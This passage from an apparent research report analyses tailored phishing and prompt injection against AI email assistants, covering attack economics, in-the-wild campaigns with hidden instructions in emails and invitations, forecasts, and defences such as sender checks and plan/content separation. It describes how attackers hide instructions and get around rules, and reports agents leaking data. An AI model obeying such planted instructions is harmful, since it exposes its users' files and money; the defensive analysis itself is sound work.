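| Tailoring has to pay for itself | Carries over | It now has to improve on the best reusable attack |
| Personal facts raise success rates | Weakens | Evidence for agents is limited to names, and a reusable attack may leave little to gain |
| Authority and urgency sometimes help | Weakens | They alerted some agents, though a deadline helped on a site that had already been useful |
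| Research costs rise with each new target | Weakens | One rehearsed attack can work on many users |
| People with no public information are hard to target personally | Fails after a hijack | The agent can supply private details |
| Failed attempts warn the target | Fails | The attacker can practise on a copy |
| Each recipient's mistake is largely separate | Fails | Users of one model share its weaknesses |
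| Past success rates are a fair guide to future ones | Fails | A single update can cut the rate by more than two thirds |

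## What cheap tailoring should change for agents and their users

### The break-even value for an agent

Tailoring pays when a success is worth more than the added cost divided by the added chance of success. For agents, the best available figure for the added chance comes from the two tasks on which Korgul and colleagues compared generic and tailored messages. Across both tasks, clicks rose from 21 to 74 of 420 runs, a gain of 12.6 per hundred. Nobody has published the cost of tailoring an attack to an agent, so the calculation borrows the three cents per email from Braunschweig:

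$0.03 / (74/420 − 21/420) ≈ $0.24.

On these figures, tailoring pays for itself if each success earns the attacker more than 24 cents. For GPT-5, the most resistant of the six models, the break-even value is about $2 (three cents divided by one extra click in 70 runs). But one extra click could easily be due to chance, and if the true gain is zero, tailoring would never pay for itself against GPT-5.

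Both figures are illustrations, not estimates of what real attackers need to earn. The three cents paid for a web search and a profile of one person, while Korgul and colleagues only reworded messages to mention the agent's task. They also counted a click as a success. If one click in 50 led to a theft, each theft would have to bring in about $12, rather than 24 cents, to cover the tailoring.

The table shows how the break-even value changes with the cost of tailoring. The lowest cost comes from *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), which reports that a model could write 1,000 personalized emails for $10 in under two hours. The highest is the cost of seven minutes of an expert's time in the Braunschweig experiment.

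| Gain from tailoring | Cost of $0.01 | Cost of $0.03 | Cost of $3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six models (12.6 points) | $0.08 | $0.24 | $28 |
| GPT-5 alone (1.4 points) | $0.70 | $2.10 | $245 |

Replacing the expert with software lowers the break-even value more than a hundredfold. Cutting the cost of tailoring further, from three cents to one, saves the attacker only 16 cents per success across the six models. Most of the effect of cheap tailoring has therefore already happened, and even much cheaper models would add little.

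### What limits attackers once tailoring is cheap

At three cents per target, cost no longer limits tailored attacks to high-value targets. But attackers still need to get the message to the agent, fit it to what the agent is doing, and gain something from the result.

Let d be the chance that the message reaches the agent, g the chance that the attacker has guessed the agent's task, and k the share of successes that the attacker can turn into money or useful information. Let Δ be the gain in success when the guess is right. If a wrong guess does no worse than a generic attack, tailoring pays when the average value of a completed theft exceeds

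c / (d × g × k × Δ).

Suppose that half the messages arrive, one guess in ten is right, and one success in 50 leads to a theft. With these invented numbers, the break-even value rises from 24 cents to about $240. An attacker who could see the user's calendar and guess correctly 80% of the time would break even at $30. Messages that never arrive would earn the attacker nothing, even if web searches and writing were free.

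A wrong guess about the agent's task can also make an attack less likely to work. In the course-registration test from *When Bots Take the Bait*, naming the right course raised compliance from 55% to 78%, but naming the wrong one lowered it to 48%. By the rule for guessing facts about people, an attacker should name a task only if the guess is right more than (55 − 48) / (78 − 48), or about 23%, of the time. Guessing right that often is easy for someone who can edit a calendar event, because an agent that opens the event probably needs its details for the task. It is harder for someone sending an email, because the user might have asked the agent to do anything.

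Where a message appears can matter more than how it is worded. In another test by Korgul and colleagues, a user asked an agent to check a candidate's profile on a copy of LinkedIn to see whether the candidate could work in the EU. The researchers tested three open-source models with the same kinds of message in four places. Attacks succeeded 4% of the time in a random post in the main feed, 9% in one of the candidate's posts, 29% in a recommendation and 52% in the profile's "About" section. The best location was 13 times as effective as the worst, while mentioning the task made messages only 3.5 times as effective. But to write in the "About" section, an attacker would have to pose as the candidate or take over the candidate's account.

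An attacker's potential gain depends on the agent's permissions. An assistant that only drafts replies for approval may give the attacker nothing, even if the message fully deceives it. An agent that can send files can give the attacker a customer list in one step. Stolen money is harder to keep, because thieves also need money mules to move it. Attacks on agents will therefore probably succeed in stealing information before they become a reliable way to steal money.

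These limits expose different people than spear phishing used to target. A junior employee with a public calendar and an assistant that is allowed to send files could be a better target than a wealthy executive whose assistant asks before every action.

### Attacks on agents in the wild

By December 2026, criminals were trying to manipulate AI assistants, but there was little public evidence that they had succeeded. Much of the press coverage also traces back to two companies that sell email security, Barracuda and Proofpoint.

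Barracuda published the clearest example on 7 October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on the company's analysis of a campaign whose emails targeted both a person and that person's AI assistant. The person saw what looked like internal correspondence, with a password-protected attachment and the password in the message. The email also contained hidden text that could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in a summary. The assistant didn't need to be able to send files or money, because the attacker wanted it to help deceive its user. The sample email came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation.

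Barracuda did not state how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino describes what the hidden text could do but doesn't report what any assistant did. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails more than a year earlier.

Another Barracuda finding involves far more emails. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes phishing emails that looked safe to conventional and AI-based filters because they contained hidden harmless text. The attackers fooled software that sorts mail, not an agent that acts for a user.

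Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* is the original source for reports of criminal prompt injection tools, including Underhill's (2026) August article, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Proofpoint found sellers on closed criminal forums advertising software that puts hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. The samples included instructions for agents to send spreadsheets to an outside address and to upload financial data.

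Proofpoint calls these methods experimental and says it is debatable whether an agent would process the instruction in one of the PDFs as the attacker intended. It had not seen attackers use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale. Its researchers speculate that attackers have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works well. Proofpoint sells protection against these attacks, so it has no commercial reason to play them down, which makes its assessment more credible. *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?* (Robb, 2025) also relies on an interview with Proofpoint and names no victim.

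Injections on public web pages are better documented but cruder. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers a study by the security company Forcepoint and one by Google that drew on a repository of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes an injection that tells any agent with access to payments, whoever it works for, to send $5,000 through a PayPal link.

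Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found similar demands for money in its own data. It also found a scam page with hidden instructions for AI advertising checkers to approve it, though it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a checker in actual use. But the most common aim, at 28.6%, was just to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe. In another 14.2%, the aim was to make it destroy data.

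The closest known case to a personalized attack on an agent is an invoice fraud that Sublime Security, another email security company, observed on 22 October 2026. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the emails went mostly to financial controllers and used the names of their companies' co-founders or chief executives. The attackers attached a made-up earlier exchange, demanded about $88,000 for a cybersecurity company's invoice, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The emails also contained an invisible instruction for agents that summarise mail or act on it.

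The senders had tailored these emails to a company and a job, as fraudsters have long tailored invoices for human readers. They didn't need to know whether the controller used an agent or what the agent was working on. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed attack in which someone used facts about an agent's user to fool the agent. Such attacks may have happened without being noticed or reported, because a file an assistant sends to a supposed colleague can look like routine work, and companies often keep their losses private.

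A widely reported warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concerns attackers who use AI agents to break into organisations' networks, so the agents are the attackers' tools and not their targets. The warning originally appeared in the NCSC's 24 November blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin, the agency found that these tools exploit no new weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability. They do make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but also easy to detect.

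The agency's annual review makes a similar forecast. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Both documents support one step in the forecast for agents, that attackers with cheaper tools first use familiar methods against more targets, but neither is evidence about attacks on assistants.

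### Five predictions for the end of 2028

The table lists five predictions and a rival forecast. The percentages are judgements, because there is no record of past attacks on agents to calculate them from.

| Forecast | Confidence | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored attacks reach the agents of ordinary users | 75% | Security companies find them almost only in the inboxes of executives, finance staff and other valuable targets |
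| Tests with old or generic attacks overstate agents' safety | 95% | Most agents that pass these tests do about as well against attacks adapted to them |
| Attackers favour pretexts over technical lures | 55% | Most confirmed losses begin with a hidden command, a fake login page or a malicious application |
| Calendars, contacts and leaked mail gain value | 65% | Criminals pay no more for these data than before, and those who have them still send generic messages |
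| Successful attacks concentrate on weaker models with broad permissions | 75% | Successes are spread across models and permissions roughly in proportion to their use |
| Rival forecast: reusable attacks with no facts about the user dominate | 85% by number, 50% by losses | Attacks containing such facts make up most detected attempts, or cause most losses |

Low break-even values are one reason to expect tailored attacks on ordinary users' agents. Another is that attackers can reach agents by accident. As automated spear phishing aimed at people spreads, more of it will arrive in inboxes that an assistant reads first. Robb notes that some assistants already acknowledge, sort and prioritise mail before their users see it.

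The attacks seen so far do not confirm the prediction. Tailoring an $88,000 invoice by hand would have been worthwhile, since $3.50 of work per target pays for itself if it persuades one more company in 25,000 to pay. The NCSC's findings fit the prediction better, because cheaper tools led to more attacks, but those attacks were on networks. The main reason to doubt the prediction is that, as Proofpoint observes, attackers still succeed by targeting people.

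Developers can train agents to resist known attacks, but attackers can then choose others. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, four of the six agents that had caught every old phishing email did much worse against adapted attacks. With the penalty for false alarms removed from the score, these four still worsened by 0.38 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The other two agents did not get worse on this measure, so the old emails overstated the safety of some agents much more than others. A buyer who relied on the old emails would see six perfect results and could not tell which agents were safe. The million emails with hidden harmless text are further evidence, since the attackers got past filters by changing what the filters examined. This prediction has the strongest support of the five, though nearly all of that support comes from laboratories.

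**Pretexts.** An attacker who asks for a file in a plausible email needs no link, attachment or hidden text, and the agent can comply using its ordinary permissions. But the attacks found by late 2026 mostly relied on technical lures. Barracuda lists four common ways to hide instructions: comments in a page's code, invisible text, encoded data and zero-width characters. The invoice fraud combined a pretext for the human reader with a hidden instruction for the agent.

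Unit 42 classifies 85.2% of the methods it found for getting past a model's safeguards as social engineering, but this supports the prediction less than it seems to. The category includes claims that the model is in a special "developer mode" and commands presented as security updates, which resemble orders to a machine more than requests from a colleague.

The published counts also miss pretexts. A scanner can find hidden text because honest senders seldom hide instructions, but it can't tell whether a plain request from someone posing as a colleague was meant for a person or an agent. Pretexts could therefore be more common than the reports suggest. Because of this, and because the experiments disagree about whether agents are worse at judging identity or at spotting technical signs, the confidence is only slightly better than even.

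**Calendars, contacts and mail.** An attacker can learn from a calendar what an agent will be working on, and from old messages how colleagues usually ask for things. Contacts supply names that the agent can match with its user's files. In *ClawSafety*, such names roughly doubled the number of secrets one agent revealed. Technology Decisions' *AI-enabled email accounts can be an insider threat* reports a controlled attack by Barracuda's own testers. They note that an email account reveals shared documents, calendar invitations and a company's structure. An attacker inside the account can also use its AI assistant to find and remove evidence of fraud.

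Attackers may not tailor their messages even when they can. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier research which found that most attackers engaged in lateral phishing sent generic messages, though many could presumably have used the old mail in the hijacked accounts. Software can now read a mailbox in minutes, which removes much of the work of tailoring, but some attackers may get enough replies from generic messages.

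The calendar tool that Proofpoint found delivers an instruction in an invitation, because some calendars add invitations before the user accepts them. An attacker can do this without knowing anything about the user's plans, so the tool isn't evidence of personalized attacks.

**Weaker models.** Attackers usually can't see which model handles an inbox, but at a few cents per message they can afford to target everyone. Successful attacks may therefore be concentrated among users with weaker agents. Against emails from Tan and colleagues' universal recipe, four weaker agents complied 27 times out of 44, and five stronger ones complied once out of 55. If 5% of users had agents like the weaker four and the rest had agents like the stronger five, that 5% would account for about 64% of the successful attacks.

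No published data show which models real victims used, so this prediction remains untested outside the laboratory. Even if it holds for the number of successful attacks, it could fail for losses, because users may trust the strongest models more and give them the broadest permissions. In the example with 5% weak agents, the stronger agents would account for more of the total losses if each successful attack on them took more than about 1.8 times as much. That threshold is imprecise because it rests on one success in 55, but it shows that a rare failure can matter when an agent has broad access.

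### The rival forecast

Attackers may not need personal facts if they can rehearse one attack and use it against many agents that share the same weaknesses. Tan and colleagues' universal recipe, whose emails contained no true facts about users, supports this forecast. They tested seven recipes on nine agents that hadn't been used to develop them, and the universal recipe had the highest average score, although its lead over the recipe refined against GPT-5.4 could be due to chance.

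In a rough comparison based on Proofpoint's prices, a $150 subscription costs less than tailoring at three cents per user once an attacker has more than 5,000 targets. This assumes the software produces attacks that work, which Proofpoint does not establish. An attacker might pay for several months before finding an attack that works.

Attacks seen by late 2026 also fit the rival forecast better than a forecast of mass personalization. The web injections were the same for every visitor, and a single kind of trick appeared in more than a million phishing emails. But attackers who plant injections in web pages can't know whose agent will visit, so the lack of personal facts there is only weak evidence of what attackers will do by email.

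Reusable attacks are therefore likely to make up most attempts, but they may not cause most losses, because they are easier to filter and less useful against a chosen target. A few well-researched attacks on agents with valuable permissions could cause greater losses than a great many crude ones, so the forecast for losses is only 50%.

The rival forecast and the prediction about ordinary users could both be right. If attackers sent nine generic messages for every tailored one, reusable attacks would dominate, but millions of people could still receive tailored messages.

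An attack can also be tailored and reusable. Korgul and colleagues point out that users often give agents nearly identical tasks, such as summarising emails, so attackers can anticipate them. An attacker could write one message that fits how assistants process invoices, without any facts about the user, and send it to every company that receives invoices. Successful attacks on ordinary users seem most likely to take this form, because there is much stronger experimental evidence that fitting the task works than that adding personal facts does.

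The figures that security companies now publish are not enough to test these forecasts, because they mainly count injections by how attackers hid or worded them and what the attackers wanted. The companies would also have to record whether each message contained true facts about the user or matched the agent's task, which model and permissions the agent had, and whether the agent did what the attacker asked.

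## Which defences still work when attacks are tailored

Tailoring makes a message look less suspicious. Training, filters and instructions to be careful all depend on a person or system noticing that a message looks wrong, so they should weaken as attackers improve. Other defences don't depend on how a message looks. If company software blocks customer records from being sent to outside addresses, it does so whether the request comes in a clumsy email or a well-researched one. This kind of rule is a fixed control, meaning that software enforces it outside the model and the wording of a message can't change the result.

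### Training people and changing how they sign in

The trial that Ho and colleagues analysed gives the best evidence on training. UC San Diego Health randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. In one group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and covered either phishing in general or the email that had just fooled them.

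Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). Across the ten emails, the average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the untrained one. By the end, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once. The health system also required an annual security course, but people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

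Training did not come close to offsetting the advantage of a well-chosen premise. About 31% of people clicked on the most effective email, which was about the holiday policy, whether or not they had been trained. For a warning about a login problem, 3.4% of the untrained group clicked, compared with an average of 1.1% across the trained groups. But the trained groups did slightly worse than the untrained group on the Outlook password reset.

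One reason is that few people studied the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Compared with people who left an interactive session unfinished, those who finished one had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Other studies disagree about whether training helps. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the participants saw a training page after falling for a simulated attack. That half went on to click 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the untrained half. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that training halved susceptibility within six to eight months, and that the monthly rate fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August. This fall is weak evidence that training works, though, because the emails may have become easier to recognise.

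Passkeys and hardware security keys can protect people even when a phishing message fools them completely. The user's device creates a separate pair of cryptographic keys for each website and never sends the private key to the site. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the private key for the web domain the browser is connected to. A fake login page has a different domain, so it can't obtain a signature that the real site will accept, and the user has no password to type in or code to read out.

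The pretext therefore doesn't matter for this kind of theft. Passkeys don't protect an account if the company still accepts a password as a fallback, and they don't stop someone from willingly emailing a file to an impostor. The same limits apply to agents. A passkey would have protected the user when Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a real password to a lookalike Microsoft page, but it would not stop an assistant that is already signed in from sending out the customer export.

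### Detecting phishing with a language model

To test whether models can detect phishing, Heiding and colleagues asked them to rate how suspicious 381 emails were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%). It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so few, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%.

All ten of Claude's misses were among 53 everyday phishing emails from online databases. It caught the other 310 emails, including all 51 personalized ones that the researchers had sent to real people. GPT-4o caught only 15% of those 51 emails and 69% of the everyday ones.

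Claude's high detection rate may not hold against an attacker who adapts. Heiding and colleagues designed their emails to persuade people, and they do not describe revising them in response to Claude's ratings. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 caught only 45% of the emails adapted to it. If adaptation lowered Claude's detection rate from 97% to 45%, about 18 times as many phishing emails would get through.

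Heiding and colleagues found that models caught more phishing when asked directly whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was. An assistant looking for a file to attach may never check whether an email is suspicious unless its software prompts it to do so as a separate step.

Detection is still worth having against mass phishing because it is cheap. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3 to $9, depending on the model. But a message should not gain any permissions by passing the detector, since almost all the Braunschweig test emails got past a commercial filter.

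### Telling the agent to be careful

Instructions can correct a mistake that a model is already able to avoid. In one scenario in 1Password's benchmark, the user asked the agent to forward meeting notes that had database passwords buried in them. Every model forwarded the notes in every run. Meller reports that six of the eight models reliably refused when given the security guide, which included a rule to read content before sharing it. Across the whole benchmark, the guide raised even the weakest model's safety score from 35% to 95%. However, nobody redesigned the traps to get around the guide, and Meller doesn't report how often it led the models to refuse legitimate work.

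Litvak tested what happens when attackers do adapt to an instruction. For about $10 a year, they can register a domain that satisfies the rule comparing the sender's domain with the link's. The table shows the average share of phishing emails that 11 models caught.

| Instructions | Ordinary phishing | Phishing with matching domains |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Put security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |
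| Compare sender and link domains | 84.6% | 43.1% |

The domain rule helped models catch ordinary phishing, but on the 73 emails with matching domains, they did worse with the rule than with almost no guidance. Some models did worse even on ordinary mail. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of phishing on average under general instructions and 75.4% under a narrow rule of this kind, apparently because it stopped considering other signs. Telling models to put security first worked against both kinds of phishing, but it also made them block more than half of legitimate emails.

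Litvak then told the models that they could block an email with matching domains if something else seemed wrong. GPT-4o mini's catch rate on the 73 emails rose from 30% to 77%, and it blocked 8% of legitimate mail. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 96% but blocked 68% of legitimate mail. An instruction that is a sensible safeguard for one model can therefore make another block too much legitimate mail to be usable.

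Litvak attributes the remaining failures to missing facts. The models couldn't look up how old a domain was or whether the company had ever dealt with its owner, so they judged by how plausible the name sounded. GPT-4o mini described one attacker's domain as "established". Better wording can't supply these facts, so Litvak recommends outside sources such as domain records and lists of approved senders. Varonis found with its strict instructions that even knowing the facts isn't always enough.

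### Controls outside the model's judgement

Varonis recommends limiting what an agent can do, regardless of how it assesses a message. The company describes its recommendations as "architectural rather than prompt-based", although one is an extra block of safety instructions. Varonis says these instructions measurably reduced failures but gives no figures, and it reports no measurements for the other controls. The argument for fixed controls therefore depends mostly on how they work, and partly on a few results from other experiments.

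#### Verifying the sender before a sensitive action

Before the agent can send a confidential file, software compares the sender's full address with the staff directory and checks that the message came from the company's mail system. The email about the customer export fails these checks because it came from a webmail account, however well the sender knows the project. For riskier requests, the software can ask the real colleague to confirm through the company's chat service or a phone number from the directory. It must never use contact details from the email.

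This defence causes delays and turns away a real colleague who is locked out and writing from home. It also fails if an attacker has taken over the colleague's account, unless the confirmation goes through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

Knowing who sent a request also doesn't settle whether they may have the file. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with a helpful but malicious website, the attack still succeeded in 12.5% of tasks on one agent and 17.9% on another when names and reference numbers were checked against a trusted register. It never succeeded when a sensitive action also had to be called for by the user or a system rule, necessary to finish the task safely, and authorised in the company's permission table. That is the strongest measured result for any control of this kind, but it comes from 56 simulated tasks, and somebody has to keep the permission table accurate.

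#### Limiting data access by who triggered the task

An agent normally has the same access whether its user or a stranger set it to work. Varonis proposes making access depend on the source of the task. The data within reach would then be

what the user may open ∩ what the agent's permissions cover ∩ what the source of the task allows,

where ∩ means that all three conditions must hold. A request from the manager could open the customer records. An email from outside might let the agent see only the manager's free hours and public documents, so the agent could believe the whole pretext and still have nothing valuable to send.

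The restriction would hinder legitimate outsiders. A customer who asks about an order needs the agent to look it up, so the company would have to allow access to that customer's records and nobody else's. Varonis does not estimate how much useful work the restriction would prevent.

An attacker may also get around the rule by waiting for the user to assign a task that involves the attacker's message. If the manager tells the assistant to deal with the morning's emails, strangers' requests become part of a trusted person's task. Planted memories, like those in the ElizaOS attack, cause the same problem. To close this gap, the software has to label each piece of content with its source and keep the label when the agent summarises or stores that content.

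#### Restricting mail to new addresses

Varonis also suggests preventing agents from writing to anyone they have not corresponded with, or requiring a person's approval for the first message. This would have blocked both leaks in its test if the attackers' addresses were new to the mailbox. It would also stop a hijacked agent from sending phishing emails to strangers in its user's name.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *ClawSafety*, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to send data to addresses outside the contact list. Software could enforce the same rule for weaker models.

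How much the rule disrupts work depends on the job. It would rarely affect an accounts clerk who deals with the same forty suppliers, but would affect a recruiter or salesperson many times a day.

An attacker could defeat a careless version of the rule with two emails. In the first, the attacker asks something harmless, such as whether the manager will be at a conference, and the agent's reply makes the attacker a previous correspondent before the second email arrives. Only addresses that the user has personally written to or approved should therefore count. The software also has to cover other ways the agent can send information, including shared documents, calendar invitations and web forms. The rule does not protect against a familiar account that an attacker has hijacked.

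#### Separating instructions from untrusted content

The most thorough defence against prompt injection is to design the agent so that outside text never determines which actions it takes. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, such as finding the latest invoice from a supplier, reading the amount and entering it in a spreadsheet. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns only the amount. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each value came from. If an attacker hides an instruction in the invoice to email the spreadsheet to a stranger, it has no effect, because the plan has no such step and the second model can't add one. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a design of this type, CaMeL, in 2025.

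Tailoring the injection to the task doesn't help the attacker add a step, but it may help them change a value, for instance by making the second model return the wrong amount or bank account. The software therefore also needs rules about which sources may supply which values. It might accept an amount from an invoice but take the account number only from the company's supplier records.

Partial separation gives less protection. Agent-E has a separate planning component, but Patlan and colleagues still hijacked it by writing instructions into its stored plan or memory. A strict design would keep outside content out of both.

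An agent that must plan before it reads a message is less flexible. It can't plan for a request such as "do whatever the client's email asks", because the steps depend on the email. Users would have to give more specific instructions or approve a new plan after the agent has read the email.

On its own, this design also offers little protection against agent phishing. If the manager has told the assistant to answer colleagues' requests for project files, sending a file is already part of the plan, and the impostor only has to ask for one. Stopping that requires the checks on the sender, the data and the destination.

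### Asking the user to approve

Human approval always makes the software stop and wait, but it protects the user only if the person approving notices that something is wrong. That person usually sees the attack through the agent's account of it.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often people notice that an agent is acting against them. Each of 303 participants completed three of nine realistic tasks with an agent the researchers had compromised. Some participants saw one warning at the start, some saw a reminder beside every reply, and some got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual.

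People noticed something wrong in 8.6% of cases with the single warning, 20.0% with the reminders and 25.0% with the alert. Fewer could describe what had gone wrong, only 2.7% with the single warning and 17.2% with the alert. In the email task, where the agent leaked information in a reply and deleted the evidence, the share who noticed rose only from 9.3% to 15%. In a web search task, where people could easily check the answer, it rose from 9.8% to 50%.

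The figures for single tasks are very rough. Li and colleagues give two conflicting sets of group sizes, and only the set with 60 people in the alert group reproduces their overall rate of 14.1%. If that set is correct, about 20 people did the email task with the alert, and three of them noticed the attack.

The study measured whether people noticed an attack, not whether they would approve a harmful action. An approval screen might do better than the alert because users see it before the damage and must decide on one specific action. It might do worse for someone who approves fifty harmless actions a day. Warnings can also reassure people. Some participants who missed the attack said the alerts made them feel safer using the system.

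Approval should work best when the user can check the request at a glance. A screen that reads "Send Dan the export he needs for his slides" only repeats the attacker's story. A more useful screen would show that the file contains 247 customer records, the address is outside the company and the manager has never written to it. Software should take those details from the mail system and the file, because a deceived agent would describe the request as it understood it. Software should also control when the user is asked for approval, since telling GPT-6 Astra when to seek confirmation did not reduce its data leaks.

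1Password uses a similar approach to release passwords to Claude. Its software treats the agent's whole request as untrusted and uses it only to find matching items in the user's vault. The user sees the items and can approve, change or refuse the selection. Approval covers only those items and expires when the agent's session ends. An agent can't release a password by itself, but a user who believes the same false story as the agent can still approve the release.

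### Removing personal information from the web

In Braunschweig, automated tailoring worked worst on the people with the most detailed public profiles. That result gives no reason to think that removing some information from a long profile would help prevent personalized attacks.

Removing nearly all public information about a person might work better, because the profiling software would then have little to use. But this is hard to do, since one forgotten staff page could supply enough. Heiding and colleagues' software usually stopped searching after two to five sources, and it produced accurate and sufficient profiles for 88% of people, though it already knew each person's affiliation and field. Researchers and salespeople also need strangers to be able to find them.

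The case for hiding personal information is even weaker for agents. An attack that fits a common task needs no facts about the user, and tests of personal facts have covered little more than names. The details most worth protecting are probably those that reveal what an agent is working on and who normally sends it requests. Most people would lose very little by making their calendars private, so that is a better first step than trying to erase a professional history.

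### How to test a defence against tailored attacks

No experiment has yet compared generic, task-tailored and user-tailored attacks on the same agent with everything else held constant. Such a test would show how much each kind of tailoring helps attackers and which defences it weakens.

Every message in the test should ask for the same thing, such as the customer export, through the same channel and from the same kind of address. The messages should also be about the same length, with irrelevant details filling the space where others have useful ones. Only two features would vary:

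| Condition | Refers to the agent's current task | Facts about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | No | None |
| Task-tailored | Yes | None |
| User-tailored | No | True |
| Tailored to both | Yes | True |
| False facts | Yes | False |

Comparing the generic and user-tailored messages measures the effect of true facts alone. Comparing the task-tailored messages with those tailored to both user and task shows whether true facts still help the attack once a message fits the task. The messages with false facts test whether the agent checks details or just responds to their presence. This test only works if the agent has a realistic mailbox where it could look the details up.

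Each run should start with a fresh copy of the agent, and its tools should work inside a simulated company. The researchers can then record separately whether the agent recognised the attack, tried to comply and caused a loss. They also need legitimate requests that resemble the attacks, including some from colleagues at unfamiliar addresses, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

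The test has to be much larger than most agent experiments so far. Detecting a rise in attack success from 10% to 15% with 80% probability takes about 680 independent runs per condition, whereas Tan and colleagues' batches contained 11 or 12 phishing emails. Repeated runs of one scenario also tend to give similar results. If the researchers run each scenario m times and the correlation between runs is ρ, they need

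1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times as many runs. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.2, roughly the minimum that Anthropic's browsing results imply, the total rises to about 1,900 runs per condition, spread over 190 scenarios. Using the same scenarios in every condition would recover some of that precision.

Attackers adapt to defences, so the test should let them revise their attacks with the defence switched on. The researchers could allow the same number of revisions in each condition and then measure success on new scenarios. Otherwise, one condition could look stronger because its attacks had been revised more or had happened to succeed in one batch.

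Running every condition with and without the defence gives its protection:

protection = 1 − (success rate with the defence / success rate without it).

Suppose a detector stops 90% of the generic attacks that would otherwise succeed, but only 40% of the user-tailored ones. A company that had tested it only on generic phishing would badly overestimate how well it was protected. A rule against sending files to new addresses should protect about equally well in all five conditions. If it doesn't, researchers can use the runs where it failed to see how the attackers got around it.
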